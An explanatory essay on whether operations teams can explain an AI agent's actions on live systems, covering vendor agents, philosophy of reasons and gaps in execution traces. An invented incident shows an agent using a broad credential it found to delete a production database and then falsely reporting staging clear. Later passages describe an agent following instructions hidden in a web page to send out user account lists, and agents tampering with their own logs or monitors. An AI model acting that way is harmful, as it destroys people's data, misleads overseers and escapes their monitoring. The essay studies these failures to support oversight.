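# Can Operations Teams Explain Why an AI Agent Acted?

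## How AI agents act on live systems, and who asks them why

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software that lets it call tools, read the results and choose its next step. Cloud and software companies now sell agents to the engineers who keep online shops, payment systems and other online services running. The agents investigate faults, change settings and run commands on systems while customers are using them. When an agent does something surprising or consequential, somebody will want to know why. An engineer can often explain what an ordinary program did by pointing to a line of code, but there may be no such line for an agent's action. The engineer instead has a log of events, some text the model wrote before acting, and the agent's answers to questions asked afterwards. It is unclear how much these explain.

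### The work that agents are joining

Software companies used to keep the programmers who wrote a service apart from the operators who ran it. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) defines DevOps as joining the two jobs to shorten development and deliver better software. Site reliability engineering, a related discipline, treats dependability as an engineering problem. Its practitioners set numerical targets for a service and control how changes reach it. The engineers who keep a live service running are its operations team, whatever their job titles.

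Much of an operations team's work follows a few routines. Monitoring software constantly collects measurements such as memory use, error rates and response times. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the software sends an alert to the on-call engineer, the team member whose turn it is to respond. A runbook gives written instructions for a routine task or a familiar fault. After a serious disruption, the team holds an incident review to work out what happened and what to change.

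Operations teams were automating this work before language models, through AIOps, which uses machine learning to spot anomalies and reduce false alarms. Wang and colleagues reserve "AgenticOps" for using agents to maintain conventional systems and "AgentOps" for maintaining the agents themselves. A team that has to explain what its agent did is doing both, since the agent is its tool and also another system that can go wrong.

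### What operations agents do in 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, previewed an operations agent in late 2025 and later released it generally, as InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reported. The product, since renamed Ops Agent, began mainly as an investigator. AWS says that an alarm or a ticket starts an investigation, and the agent then compares measurements with recent code changes and deployments and reports a probable cause with a suggested remedy. In an AWS demonstration, the agent took four minutes to trace a burst of server errors to a recent deployment that had overloaded a database. AWS also reports that across nine teams in Amazon's advertising business in April and May 2026, 86% of tickets received an automated analysis and investigation time fell by 58%. These figures come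 from the product's seller and don't measure how often the analysis was right.

During 2026 the agent moved from diagnosis towards action. According to AWS's *What's new*, the product's list of changes, customers could first let the agent carry out "directed actions", which are operations that an engineer explicitly requests, on 25 August. Read-only actions are available by default, but customers must enable actions that create or modify anything. In November, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company added guidance on expanded actions in outside services, including the code host GitHub and the paging service PagerDuty. The agent has to propose the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

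Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes that customers can choose for its SRE Agent: Review, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, and Autonomous, in which the agent acts and then reports. New agents start in Review, and Microsoft recommends that mode for incidents in production, the live version of a service. Yet it lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which govern what happens when an alert arrives. Review mode holds operations on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for approval, but the agent can still send emails, post messages and query outside data without approval unless the customer adds separate rules.

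Smaller vendors promise more, or at least state their promises more boldly. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird's agent acts as incident commander, the role that directs the response to an outage, and brings in people when their judgement is needed. The article also cites a broadcast interview in which NeuBird's president said the agent can help roll out a security patch in milliseconds to seconds, under the customer's policies and approvals. A person can't approve a patch in milliseconds, so the claim presumably concerns patches that a standing policy has cleared in advance. The monitoring company Honeycomb (2026) announced agents that pursue goals set by the team and act only within fixed limits. By December, it was also promising that the agents link every finding to its source.

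*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, examines how much authority such agents have in service operations generally. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority in the narrower field of delivery pipelines, the automated steps that test and release new code. An agent with data-plane authority can affect one pass through the pipeline, for example by writing a patch or rerunning a test, while an agent with control-plane authority can change the approval rules or release policy for every later pass. They found no publicly documented system that gives agents control-plane authority without human approval. Their evidence came partly from vendors' documentation, which they acknowledge may be incomplete or biased by marketing.

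Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users feel the waiting defeats the purpose of automation. To address this, AWS has offered Greenlight in preview since 1 December 2026. The service translates a customer's rules into formal statements and uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will follow them. Such a proof could establish whether an agent can break the rules, but it would not explain why the agent chose one permitted action over another, and a permitted action can still be a bad mistake.

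### One run, step by step

The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the instructions, runs the tools, enforces permissions and keeps the logs. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that an agent needs at least a loop, a set of tools and some management of what the model reads; without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives an example of these parts in use, which begins when an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a service called prod-api.

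The alert serves as the instruction. The harness combines it with a standing text called the system prompt. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the system prompt includes the agent's role, notes from earlier sessions, advice on each tool and rules of conduct. Together, the alert and the system prompt form the context, which is all the information the model has when it produces its next output, apart from what it learned in training. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) stresses that the harness determines which observations enter the context and in what form.

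The model then produces text, which often begins with written reasoning, or a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem before acting or answering. Some model providers return only a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, so the operations team may never see the original. Next, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a query for the last two hours of memory readings. The model can only write this request, and the harness carries it out or rejects it.

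At this point the harness checks what the agent can reach and whether it must ask before acting. People easily confuse these two checks because the terms for them aren't settled. Microsoft calls the first "permissions" and the second "run mode". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "sandboxing" for the boundary that the harness can enforce, and "permissions" for what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. When someone reports after an accident that the agent "had permission", it helps to ask whether they mean that it could reach the system or that it could act without asking.

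The harness adds the tool's result to the context, and the model uses the longer context to choose its next step. In Microsoft's example, the results show memory at 94% and climbing, no recent deployment, and an earlier incident that a restart had fixed. The agent proposes a restart, an engineer clicks Approve, the harness runs the command, and a further check finds memory down to 42%. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. In long runs, once the context grows past a limit, the harness compresses it or drops the oldest part. Wang and colleagues warn that early but important instructions can disappear this way, so the agent may be working from different information late in a run than it had near the start.

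An agent's run leaves behind an execution trace, a time-ordered record of inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and errors. Its exact contents depend on the harness and the telemetry standard the harness follows. Microsoft's audit trail records the agent's identity, the operation, the time, the result and the trigger, which is "the diagnosis or condition that led to the action". When the trigger is a diagnosis, it is one the agent made itself.

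An agent's failure can be harder to locate than a bug in a program's source code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* that there may be no single faulty statement to repair, because the failure can start in the model, the harness, a tool's interface or some interaction among them. They also learned from interviews with 20 builders of software-engineering agents that a provider can change an agent's behaviour by updating its model, even when the team has changed nothing.

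### An invented incident

The following incident is invented, but real reports of agents deleting databases are common enough that Wheatley mentions them in passing. An online shop keeps customers' orders in a production database and has a staging copy where engineers test changes. When staging runs short of disk space, an engineer tells an agent to free some.

The agent opens the team's runbook, which allows the removal of old volumes (units of disk storage that a server can attach). It lists the volumes and finds two, `orders-db-stg` and `orders-db`. It also finds a credential (a stored key that grants access) that works for both. The agent deletes `orders-db`, which is production, and reports that staging is clear. But staging is as full as before, and the shop has lost its live order database.

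Why did the agent do it? A deciding factor is something in an agent's situation without which it would have been less likely to act as it did, and the story offers four candidates:

- The two names are similar, and nothing in `orders-db` marks it as the one that matters.
- The runbook speaks of "old volumes" without defining old or confining the advice to staging.
- Neither volume carries a label that states its environment, production or staging.
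- The credential reaches further than the task required.

Several of these factors may have worked together, and the sequence of events alone does not show which. The credential's broad permissions help explain the damage, whether or not they help explain the agent's choice, because a narrower credential would have blocked the deletion even if the agent had still attempted it.

Some current products would have prevented this accident. Microsoft's agent refuses every delete command and sends the user to the ordinary control panel. AWS's agent, according to Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, receives temporary credentials that cover only the operation and resource a person has approved. That would protect `orders-db` from an agent approved to clear `orders-db-stg`, but not if an engineer confused the two names and approved the wrong deletion.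 The invented agent is less restricted because it has a command line and can use any credentials it finds.

### Who asks, and how long they have

If the harness had paused for approval, the first person to ask why would have been the engineer reviewing the request, who has seconds, perhaps a minute or two. Microsoft's sample request is about as long as a text message. It names the slow service, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons. In the shop's case, the engineer needs to know why the agent chose this volume. A good answer would show that the agent has mistaken `orders-db` for part of staging while the engineer can still press Deny, which nobody who asks later can do. Engineers may not keep this chance to intervene, because Microsoft advises customers to watch an agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they always approve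 to Autonomous. The agent then takes those actions without anyone asking why beforehand.

When the shop's checkout fails and an alert arrives, the on-call engineer has minutes to respond and may not even know that an agent was at work. The engineer needs to find out what the agent has changed, whether it is still running, and whether anyone can undo the change. At this stage, the reason for the deletion matters mostly because it helps predict what the agent will do next. If the agent treats every volume without a staging suffix as old, it could delete other databases too. Since August, AWS has offered a running summary beside the full timeline of an investigation, and a way to message the agent while it works. Barnes and colleagues warn that when it is unclear whether the agent or the on-call engineer is in charge, the fix may come late or the two may work against each other. They raise this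 as a problem for research and do not measure how often it happens.

An incident review takes place over days, which leaves time to run experiments and question the agent. The reviewer wants to know which factors decided the agent's action, because each calls for a different repair: new names, a rewritten runbook, environment labels, or an access key with narrower permissions. If the runbook's wording was to blame, renaming the volumes won't prevent a repeat of the accident. AWS customers can already reopen a finished investigation with its earlier context intact, or branch off from any message in it to try another line of inquiry, but a fluent answer obtained this way may still be false.

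Auditors and affected customers are outside the team and ask last, often weeks afterwards. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules and the law, and so asks who gave the agent that key, who approved the deletion, and whether the record is complete. AWS's CloudTrail activity log ties every directed action to the operator who approved it. If an agent ran without approval, the auditor has to find out who set it running and on what terms. The customer whose order has vanished will probably never see a log. "The agent confused two names" may be true, but it would be a poor reply to that customer, who is asking for accountability, meaning an identified party who must answer for the deletion, accept judgement on it, and bear the consequences or put things right.

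## What counts as a reason for an agent's action

People who ask "Why did the agent delete `orders-db`?" may want to know what caused the deletion, what consideration the agent acted on, what would justify the deletion, or why the agent deleted that volume and not another. A true answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. Philosophers drew most of these distinctions with humans in mind, and they disagree about whether a machine can have reasons in the same sense.

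### Four meanings of "why"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason using Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action, and Othello has none, because Desdemona is faithful. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, which for Othello is her supposed infidelity. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action, here the fact that Othello believes she has been unfaithful.

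Naming a cause is the easiest way to answer why the shop's incident happened, but the answer may be useless. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means providing some information about its causal history. The history of this deletion includes the full disk, the engineer's request, the runbook, the two names and the credential, as well as the electricity supply. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that showing someone a chain of causes doesn't by itself explain anything to them, since people usually care about only a few of the causes.

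The agent presumably acted on the consideration that `orders-db` was an old staging volume, which was false. Whether it had a reason for its action depends on how the action is described. In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson analyses a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, paired with a belief that this action is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Lighting the room and alerting the prowler are the same action under two descriptions, and his reason belongs only to the first. Likewise, the agent may have had a reason to delete the volume named `orders-db` but none to destroy the shop's live orders, although one command did both. An honest reply to a customer who asks why it destroyed the orders has to describe a mistake, because the agent had no reason to destroy them.

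A justification, in Miller's sense, is an account of why a decision is good, and it need not describe how anyone reached that decision. Nothing justified deleting a production database, though one could still ask whether the deletion was reasonable given the information in the agent's context. The Stanford Encyclopedia covers a parallel dispute. In an example from Judith Thomson, you flip a light switch at home and, by a freak coincidence, burn your neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that you ought not to have flipped it, since nobody could have foreseen the harm. The shop's agent has a weaker excuse, because two unlabelled volumes with similar names are a warning. "The runbook allows the removal of old volumes" is also an attempt at justification, and an agent could produce that sentence even if the runbook had played no part in its choice.

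People who ask why something happened often don't say what they are contrasting it with. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while a failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Philosophers call what happened the fact and what it is contrasted with the foil. On Lipton's account, a good answer typically cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In another of his examples, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford sent none. If both universities invited him, the Monash invitation was still a cause of his going there, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

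By this test, none of the four candidate factors in the shop's incident explains why the agent deleted `orders-db` rather than `orders-db-stg`. The credential worked for both volumes, neither volume had a label, and the runbook's wording covered both. The names differed, but the `-stg` suffix should have led the agent to the right volume. Something the story leaves out must have determined the choice. Perhaps `orders-db` was created earlier or came first in the list, or perhaps it was chance.

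The same factors are better explanations when the foil is different. The missing label helps explain why the agent deleted the production volume rather than recognising it as production. The credential explains why the command succeeded rather than failing with an access error. An engineer who wants a usable answer should therefore say what they expected to happen instead. Miller reports from Lipton's work that, without a specific foil, "why did it do that?" can become a request for every cause. Some philosophers reply that people do sometimes want the whole causal story, and a reviewer compiling a timeline may want it too.

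### Whether an agent has reasons at all

Causes and contrasts apply to any event, including a burst pipe, but a consideration seems to need someone to consider it. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett separates two senses of "why": "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to be. The deletion certainly has a "how come?" answer, but it is disputed whether it also has a "what for?" answer that belongs to the agent and not just to the engineer who set the agent running.

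Philosophers long took motivating reasons to be mental states, so a machine without a mind would have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a minority view now, because people usually weigh facts about the world when they decide how to act. Othello, for example, weighs Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not his own state of mind. But most accounts still require whoever acts to have a belief about the consideration they act on, or a similar attitude toward it, so it still matters whether AI agents believe anything.

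The case for saying that AI agents act for reasons begins with Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett asked how one might predict a chess computer's moves. One could trace its circuits using the laws of physics (the physical stance) or follow its program (the design stance), but the best machines were already too complicated for either. One can still predict the moves by assuming that the machine has certain information and goals, then working out the most sensible move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He thought it misplaced to worry whether the computer really has beliefs, because what one calls them makes no difference to the predictions.

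Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a stronger answer to the worry that this is only pretending. To send someone a picture of 900 black and white dots, you could list every dot, but if the dots form regular bars, you can send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. By his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. Beliefs are real in this sense if talk of beliefs captures an order in behaviour that a list of physical events would miss. In his example from *The intentional stance*, Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares. They still miss something real if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, the shop's agent could have deleted the volume with a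 different command, and a description of the arithmetic inside the model would miss that both commands would be attempts to free disk space on staging.

Jerry Fodor held the rival view that beliefs must be structures inside the head, formulae in a "language of thought". The best argument for a view of this kind starts from Davidson's observation that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may know both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy a rude neighbour, and act on only one of these. The vacuuming looks the same either way, so it seems that something inside the person must make one of them the real reason. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence of his own position that two observers may interpret the same woman differently and each predict some of her actions better than the other,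 with no fact to settle whose account is right. That would not satisfy a reviewer who must choose between rewriting a runbook and labelling volumes, and who needs to know which one mattered.

But the inner view sets a demanding standard that a neural network may not meet. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that common-sense psychology takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states" (quoted in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*) with a causal role, and that some neural-network models contain no such states. A language model is a far larger neural network, and somebody would have to look inside it to find out whether it contains them. If its information about staging and production is spread across the same numbers as everything else it has learned, there may be no separate part to identify as the belief that `orders-db` is staging.

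Recent writers on AI divide along similar lines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language-model agents have beliefs and desires even by Fodor's standard, because their language of thought is English. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows Dennett in holding that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality; a model's words could be about something without the model meaning anything by them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts the intentional stance as a helpful tool but warns that a model's apparent beliefs are less stable than a person's or an animal's, because a change of context easily alters them and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Questioning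 an agent afterwards, when the context has changed, may therefore not reveal why it acted.

An operations team does not need to settle the dispute, because both sides accept that beliefs affect behaviour. Fodor's inner structures cause behaviour. Dennett holds that a predictive pattern of belief also has causal power, which can be tested by varying the conditions. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, whose power to draw a crowd depends much more on whether passers-by in New York or Tokyo can read it than on its lettering. On either view, if the agent deleted `orders-db` because it took the volume for staging, it would ordinarily have been less likely to delete a volume it took for production. The team can therefore call the agent's mistake about the volume a deciding factor without finding a sentence inside the model or showing that the model is conscious.

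### A sceptical argument about the record

Suppose that agents have reasons at least in this minimal sense. A sceptic can still doubt that an operations team learns them from what a run leaves behind:

1. To explain the reason for an action is to name a factor that made a difference to it.
2. Operators see text and events, not the computation that produced the action.
3. Text can omit or misstate what made the difference.
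4. So the record alone does not establish the reason.

The events don't fill the gap left by the text, because their order alone doesn't show which of them led to the deletion.

Before 1963 many philosophers would have rejected the opening premise. They thought that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with doing most to overturn that consensus. On the older view, to give a reason is to give the best interpretation of a pattern of behaviour. When a driver nears a turn and raises his arm, we know from the rules of the road that he is signalling, and nothing further needs explaining. Davidson replied that this shows the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. He might have been waving to a friend. The older view has some force when there is a long history of behaviour to interpret. If an agent has cleared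 staging volumes every week for a year and touched nothing else, we can fairly say what it is trying to do. But a single deletion can be interpreted in many ways, and a reviewer who wants to prevent another needs to know what to change.

Operators ordinarily see only text and events, but they can add evidence by experiment. An engineer could label the volumes, give a copy of the agent the same task and see whether it still picks `orders-db`. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself as it might have been, but that we usually have to settle for a similar case. A counterfactual rerun, which restarts the agent from a saved point with one thing changed, comes closer to that ideal than any experiment on a person could. Such experiments add to the record, so being able to run them is no objection to the sceptic's conclusion about the record alone.

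An agent's written reasoning can omit or misstate what made the difference to its action, as people's explanations do. That would be true if the text misled in one run in a thousand or in half of them, and it takes experiments on written reasoning to tell how often it happens. The reasoning may also help cause the action, because the model produces its tool call with that reasoning already in its context. A sentence such as "`orders-db` looks like an old staging copy" may be one of the causes of the deletion, or it may have no effect because something the text never mentions had already fixed the choice.

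Whether the record can establish the agent's reason then depends largely on what "establish" means. If it means proof beyond doubt, the record fails, but so does nearly all evidence about anyone's reasons, and courts and historians still draw conclusions from such evidence. Miller describes the usual method, inference to the best explanation, in which a hypothesis is probably true if it would explain the data and no rival explains them as well. If the trace shows the agent looking up creation dates just before the deletion, and its written reasoning mentions that `orders-db` is the older volume, age becomes a much stronger candidate. The method can't settle the matter when rivals explain the data equally well. A vague runbook, missing labels and similar names would each explain the log the shop actually has, so the log is no help in ranking them. The sceptic is right about such cases, but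 that doesn't make the record worthless.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent's context had contained two encouragements to delete, either of which would have been enough: the runbook's line about old volumes, and a note from an earlier session that described `orders-db` as obsolete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), counterfactual theories start from the idea that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. If either the line or the note is removed, the other still leads to the deletion. The simplest test based on this idea therefore implies, absurdly, that neither was a cause, and removing them one at a time would not identify either as a deciding factor. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, in Miller's informal version, a set of events can be the cause if changing them would have prevented the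 outcome and none of them is irrelevant. The line and the note together meet this definition, and if a team corrects only one of them, the other will lead to the same accident again.

The order of events can complicate this further. In Miller's example, a man's remote control would have unlocked his car if his wife had not already unlocked it with the key. Similarly, if the agent decided on the deletion after reading the note and opened the runbook only later, the note led to the deletion, though the runbook would have done so without it. The informal test still picks out the pair, so it misses this difference. The difference hardly matters for the repair, since both texts need correcting, but it matters to someone who wants to know which consideration the agent acted on.

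Chance raises a different problem. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and software usually draws one at random. If the agent faced exactly the shop's situation 100 times, it might delete `orders-db` in 30 runs and `orders-db-stg` in the other 70. Nothing in the starting context would distinguish the bad runs from the good ones. *The Explanation of Chance Events* (Percival, 1999) discusses how Lewis dealt with a similar puzzle in physics. He separated the question of why an event occurred from the question of why it occurred rather than another. The first question has an answer because a chance event has a causal history. But if the same history could have led to either outcome, it can't explain why one occurred rather than the other. A computer's random draws usually come from a formula, so something did determine this one, but knowing the number that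 determined it wouldn't help anyone fix the agent.

The useful claim for a team is about probability. Suppose labels would have cut the agent's wrong choices from 30 runs in 100 to one. Their absence was then a deciding factor, even though the agent usually chose correctly without them. A single rerun that goes well therefore shows very little.

Finally, suppose the agent had deleted `orders-db-stg`, as the engineer wanted, but only because it mistook the volume's creation date for the date of last use and concluded that nobody needed it. The volume was in fact disposable, because the tests that used it had finished that morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who glances at a stopped clock, believes that it is five o'clock, which it happens to be, and leaves for an appointment. Some philosophers hold that this person just got lucky and was not guided by the fact that it was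 five, though others dispute the argument. The agent was lucky in much the same way, since it reached a true conclusion through a false belief. The deletion would trigger no alerts or customer complaints, and an engineer who approved the request would have approved the right deletion. The agent could therefore go on misreading dates until it deleted an old volume that was still in use.

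## What logs and traces record, and what they leave out

A reviewer who wants to know why the agent deleted `orders-db` will start with the execution trace. The trace's contents depend largely on settings that somebody chose before the incident. Under the default settings of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, the trace might not show which volume the agent deleted.

### How a run becomes a trace

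Telemetry is the data software sends out about its own operation. The OpenTelemetry project publishes conventions for naming and arranging this data, so that one company's tools can read what another company's software produces. The project formed a group for generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide to the conventions from the database company Greptime. The group began with single calls to a model and later added agents and their tools.

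The basic record is a span, which gives the start, end and outcome of one operation. When the shop's engineer asks the agent to free disk space, code in the harness opens a span called `invoke_agent`. It then opens a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The spans share a trace identifier, and each one except the top span also holds its parent's identifier, so viewing software can draw the run as a tree. Attributes are named values attached to a span, such as the model's name or the number of tokens (pieces of text) it read. Events are separate records that can hold the full text of a model call, and a team can store them under different rules from the spans.

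A parent link means one operation ran inside another, not that one step was the reason for the next. In the shop's trace, the model call that requested the deletion and the deletion itself are both children of `invoke_agent`. A reader can connect them by their order, and possibly by an identifier that appears in both the model's request and the tool's span. But the request is part of the message text, which the harness doesn't record by default.

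### Required and optional fields

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every `invoke_agent` span to record the name of the operation and the name of the model provider. The span must also record several other attributes when they are available, including the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the model requested. If the operation fails, the span must record the type of error. Token counts and the name of the model that produced the response are only recommended. The system instructions, the messages sent to and returned by the model, and the tool definitions are all opt-in, although a reviewer would want to read these first.

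The rules for tools are looser still. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the operation's name is the only attribute that every `execute_tool` span must carry. The tool's name is recommended, while its arguments and result are recorded only if the user opts in. OpenTelemetry's reason is that instructions and messages are sensitive and often large, so software should leave them out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates the conventions with Microsoft's coding assistant VS Code Copilot, which by default sends model names, token counts and durations, but sends no prompts or tool arguments until the user changes a setting.

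OpenTelemetry published these rules in spring 2026. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The conventions still had "Development" status, which means their names and structures could change. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of older software to keep sending the old format unless the user selects the new one. Two products can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same fact.

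The table below gives an invented trace for the shop's incident. The agent has one tool for reading files and another for running commands.

| Span | Recorded by default | Added if the team opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent storage-helper` | Provider, model, 20 s, no error | Request to free disk space on staging |
| `chat`, first call | 2 s, stopped to use a tool | Request to read the runbook |
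| `execute_tool read_file` | 0.1 s, no error | Runbook text, including the line on old volumes |
| `chat`, second call | 2 s, stopped to use a tool | Command to list the volumes |
| `execute_tool run_command` | 1 s, no error | `orders-db` and `orders-db-stg`, with no labels |
| `chat`, third call | 3 s, stopped to use a tool | Command to search for a credential |
| `execute_tool run_command` | 1 s, no error | The credential |
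| `chat`, fourth call | 6 s, stopped to use a tool | Any reasoning the provider returned; command to delete `orders-db` |
| `execute_tool run_command` | 2 s, no error | Confirmation that `orders-db` is gone |
| `chat`, fifth call | 2 s, finished | Report that staging is clear |

By default, the three `run_command` spans differ only in their timing. Nothing marks the last one as a deletion, and it ended without an error because the command worked. The standard's `finish_reasons` field records only why the model stopped producing text, for instance to call a tool. A team with this trace would have to look for the deletion in the storage system's log and match the times.

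The opt-in column is far more useful, but it also copies a working credential into the telemetry, where anyone who can read traces could use it. For production systems, OpenTelemetry therefore describes storing the text elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting only a reference to it on the span. Greptime reports that most teams in production end up doing this. The two stores may then have different retention periods. If the team deletes message text after 30 days and spans after 90, an auditor who arrives in the seventh week will find references to deleted text.

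### Gaps that remain after opting in

Even when the messages are saved, a reviewer can't assume that the model read exactly what the trace contains. OpenTelemetry lets software filter or shorten messages before recording them. The model provider's servers can also remove text after the harness sends it. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to reasoning in its Claude models, explains that for some older models the servers remove reasoning from earlier turns. Newer models keep that reasoning, but changing models can remove it. For example, if a harness switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, the servers drop the earlier turns' reasoning without reporting an error. A trace recorded on the customer's side could therefore include text that was not in the model's context when it chose its action.

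Permissions are another gap. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no attributes for what a credential allows, who approved an action or whether the harness had to ask before acting. A team can add such fields, but it has to do so before an incident. If an engineer narrows the shop's credential an hour after the deletion, someone who checks it the next day will see narrower permissions than the agent had and might wrongly conclude that the command should have failed.

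It can also be unclear which version of a model responded. A harness may request a model by a general name, and the provider then chooses a dated version to answer. In Greptime's example, a request for `gpt-4o` might get a response from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Because providers update their models, a reviewer may not be able to tell from the requested name alone which version to test. Recording the exact version is recommended but not required.

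Some runs leave no trace, because busy services often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that software should set when a span opens so that sampling rules can use them. These include the operation, provider and model, which would be the same for a harmless run and for the one that destroyed the orders. A sampling rule applied at the start can't favour runs that end badly, because their outcome isn't known yet. Teams that store text externally have some protection, since OpenTelemetry recommends uploading the text whether or not the system keeps the span.

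### Recording from inside and outside the agent

Researchers have tried to build fuller records than the standard provides. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a logging package that records three "surfaces" of a run:

- The operational surface covers the agent's own functions: which one ran, a summary of its arguments and result, how long it took and any error.
- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, answers and any plans or reasoning.
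- The contextual surface covers dealings with outside systems, such as databases, file stores and web services.

AgentTrace wraps the agent's functions, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. Each wrapper writes one record when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails. To log reasoning, the package looks for a marked section in the model's output. If there isn't one, it passes the output on without recording any reasoning. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no measurement of it. Their paper presents a design, with no trial on a real or staged incident, so it doesn't show whether the three surfaces would help anyone find a cause faster.

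Any logger inside the agent's software has trouble recording what happens outside it. Suppose the shop's agent had written a script called `cleanup.sh` and run that instead of a delete command. The agent's log would show one successful tool call with the script's name. If the script had started other programs, known as child processes, the log would contain only what they printed.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (*AgentSight*, 2025) built a tool to close this gap by monitoring agents from the operating system. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the system's core. One set of probes reads the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts it. Another set records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make. The tool matches the two streams by tracing each program back to the agent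 that started it, looking for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and checking whether file names, addresses or commands in the response reappear in the system's activity. A second language model then reads the combined record and comments on anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows the coding agent Claude Code by running each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, writing code took 4.9% longer, exploring a code repository 3.4% longer and compiling it 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. Those figures suggest that a team could leave AgentSight running without slowing its agents much, although three runs are few for tasks whose length varies with the steps the model takes.

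The AgentSight paper also reports three test cases. In the first, an agent building a program followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, covering the steps from the page visit to the transfer, and the second model flagged an attack. In another case, AgentSight detected an agent repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. The third involved six coding agents working together, and the record showed that they were delaying one another by competing for locked files. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

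In the shop's incident, AgentSight could show that a particular model response led to a particular deletion, even one carried out by a script, but not why the model wrote that response. AlSayyad and colleagues similarly criticise AgentSight for offering only a limited link between what an agent infers and what the system does. But AgentTrace has no better access to the model's inferences, because both tools depend on text that the provider chooses to send.

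AgentSight does have an advantage when the agent can reach its own log. AgentTrace keeps files on the local machine, and an agent with a command line and the right access could alter or delete them, either deliberately or while clearing disk space. Zheng and colleagues call their observation points "tamper-proof", though an agent with administrator rights might still manage to stop the monitor. Immediately sending a copy to storage that the agent has no credential for would be safer. Even a protected log can contain false statements by the agent, such as the report in the sample trace that staging is clear.

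The wider research on logging shows similar gaps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, including work on producing and analysing logs. Logging systems commonly keep the inputs, outputs, timings and context of each step, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. According to the survey, this is because software can observe an input or a duration directly, whereas somebody has to expose the reasoning and connect the permissions to the action. The survey mainly covers systems that researchers proposed, so it is weaker evidence about what companies record.

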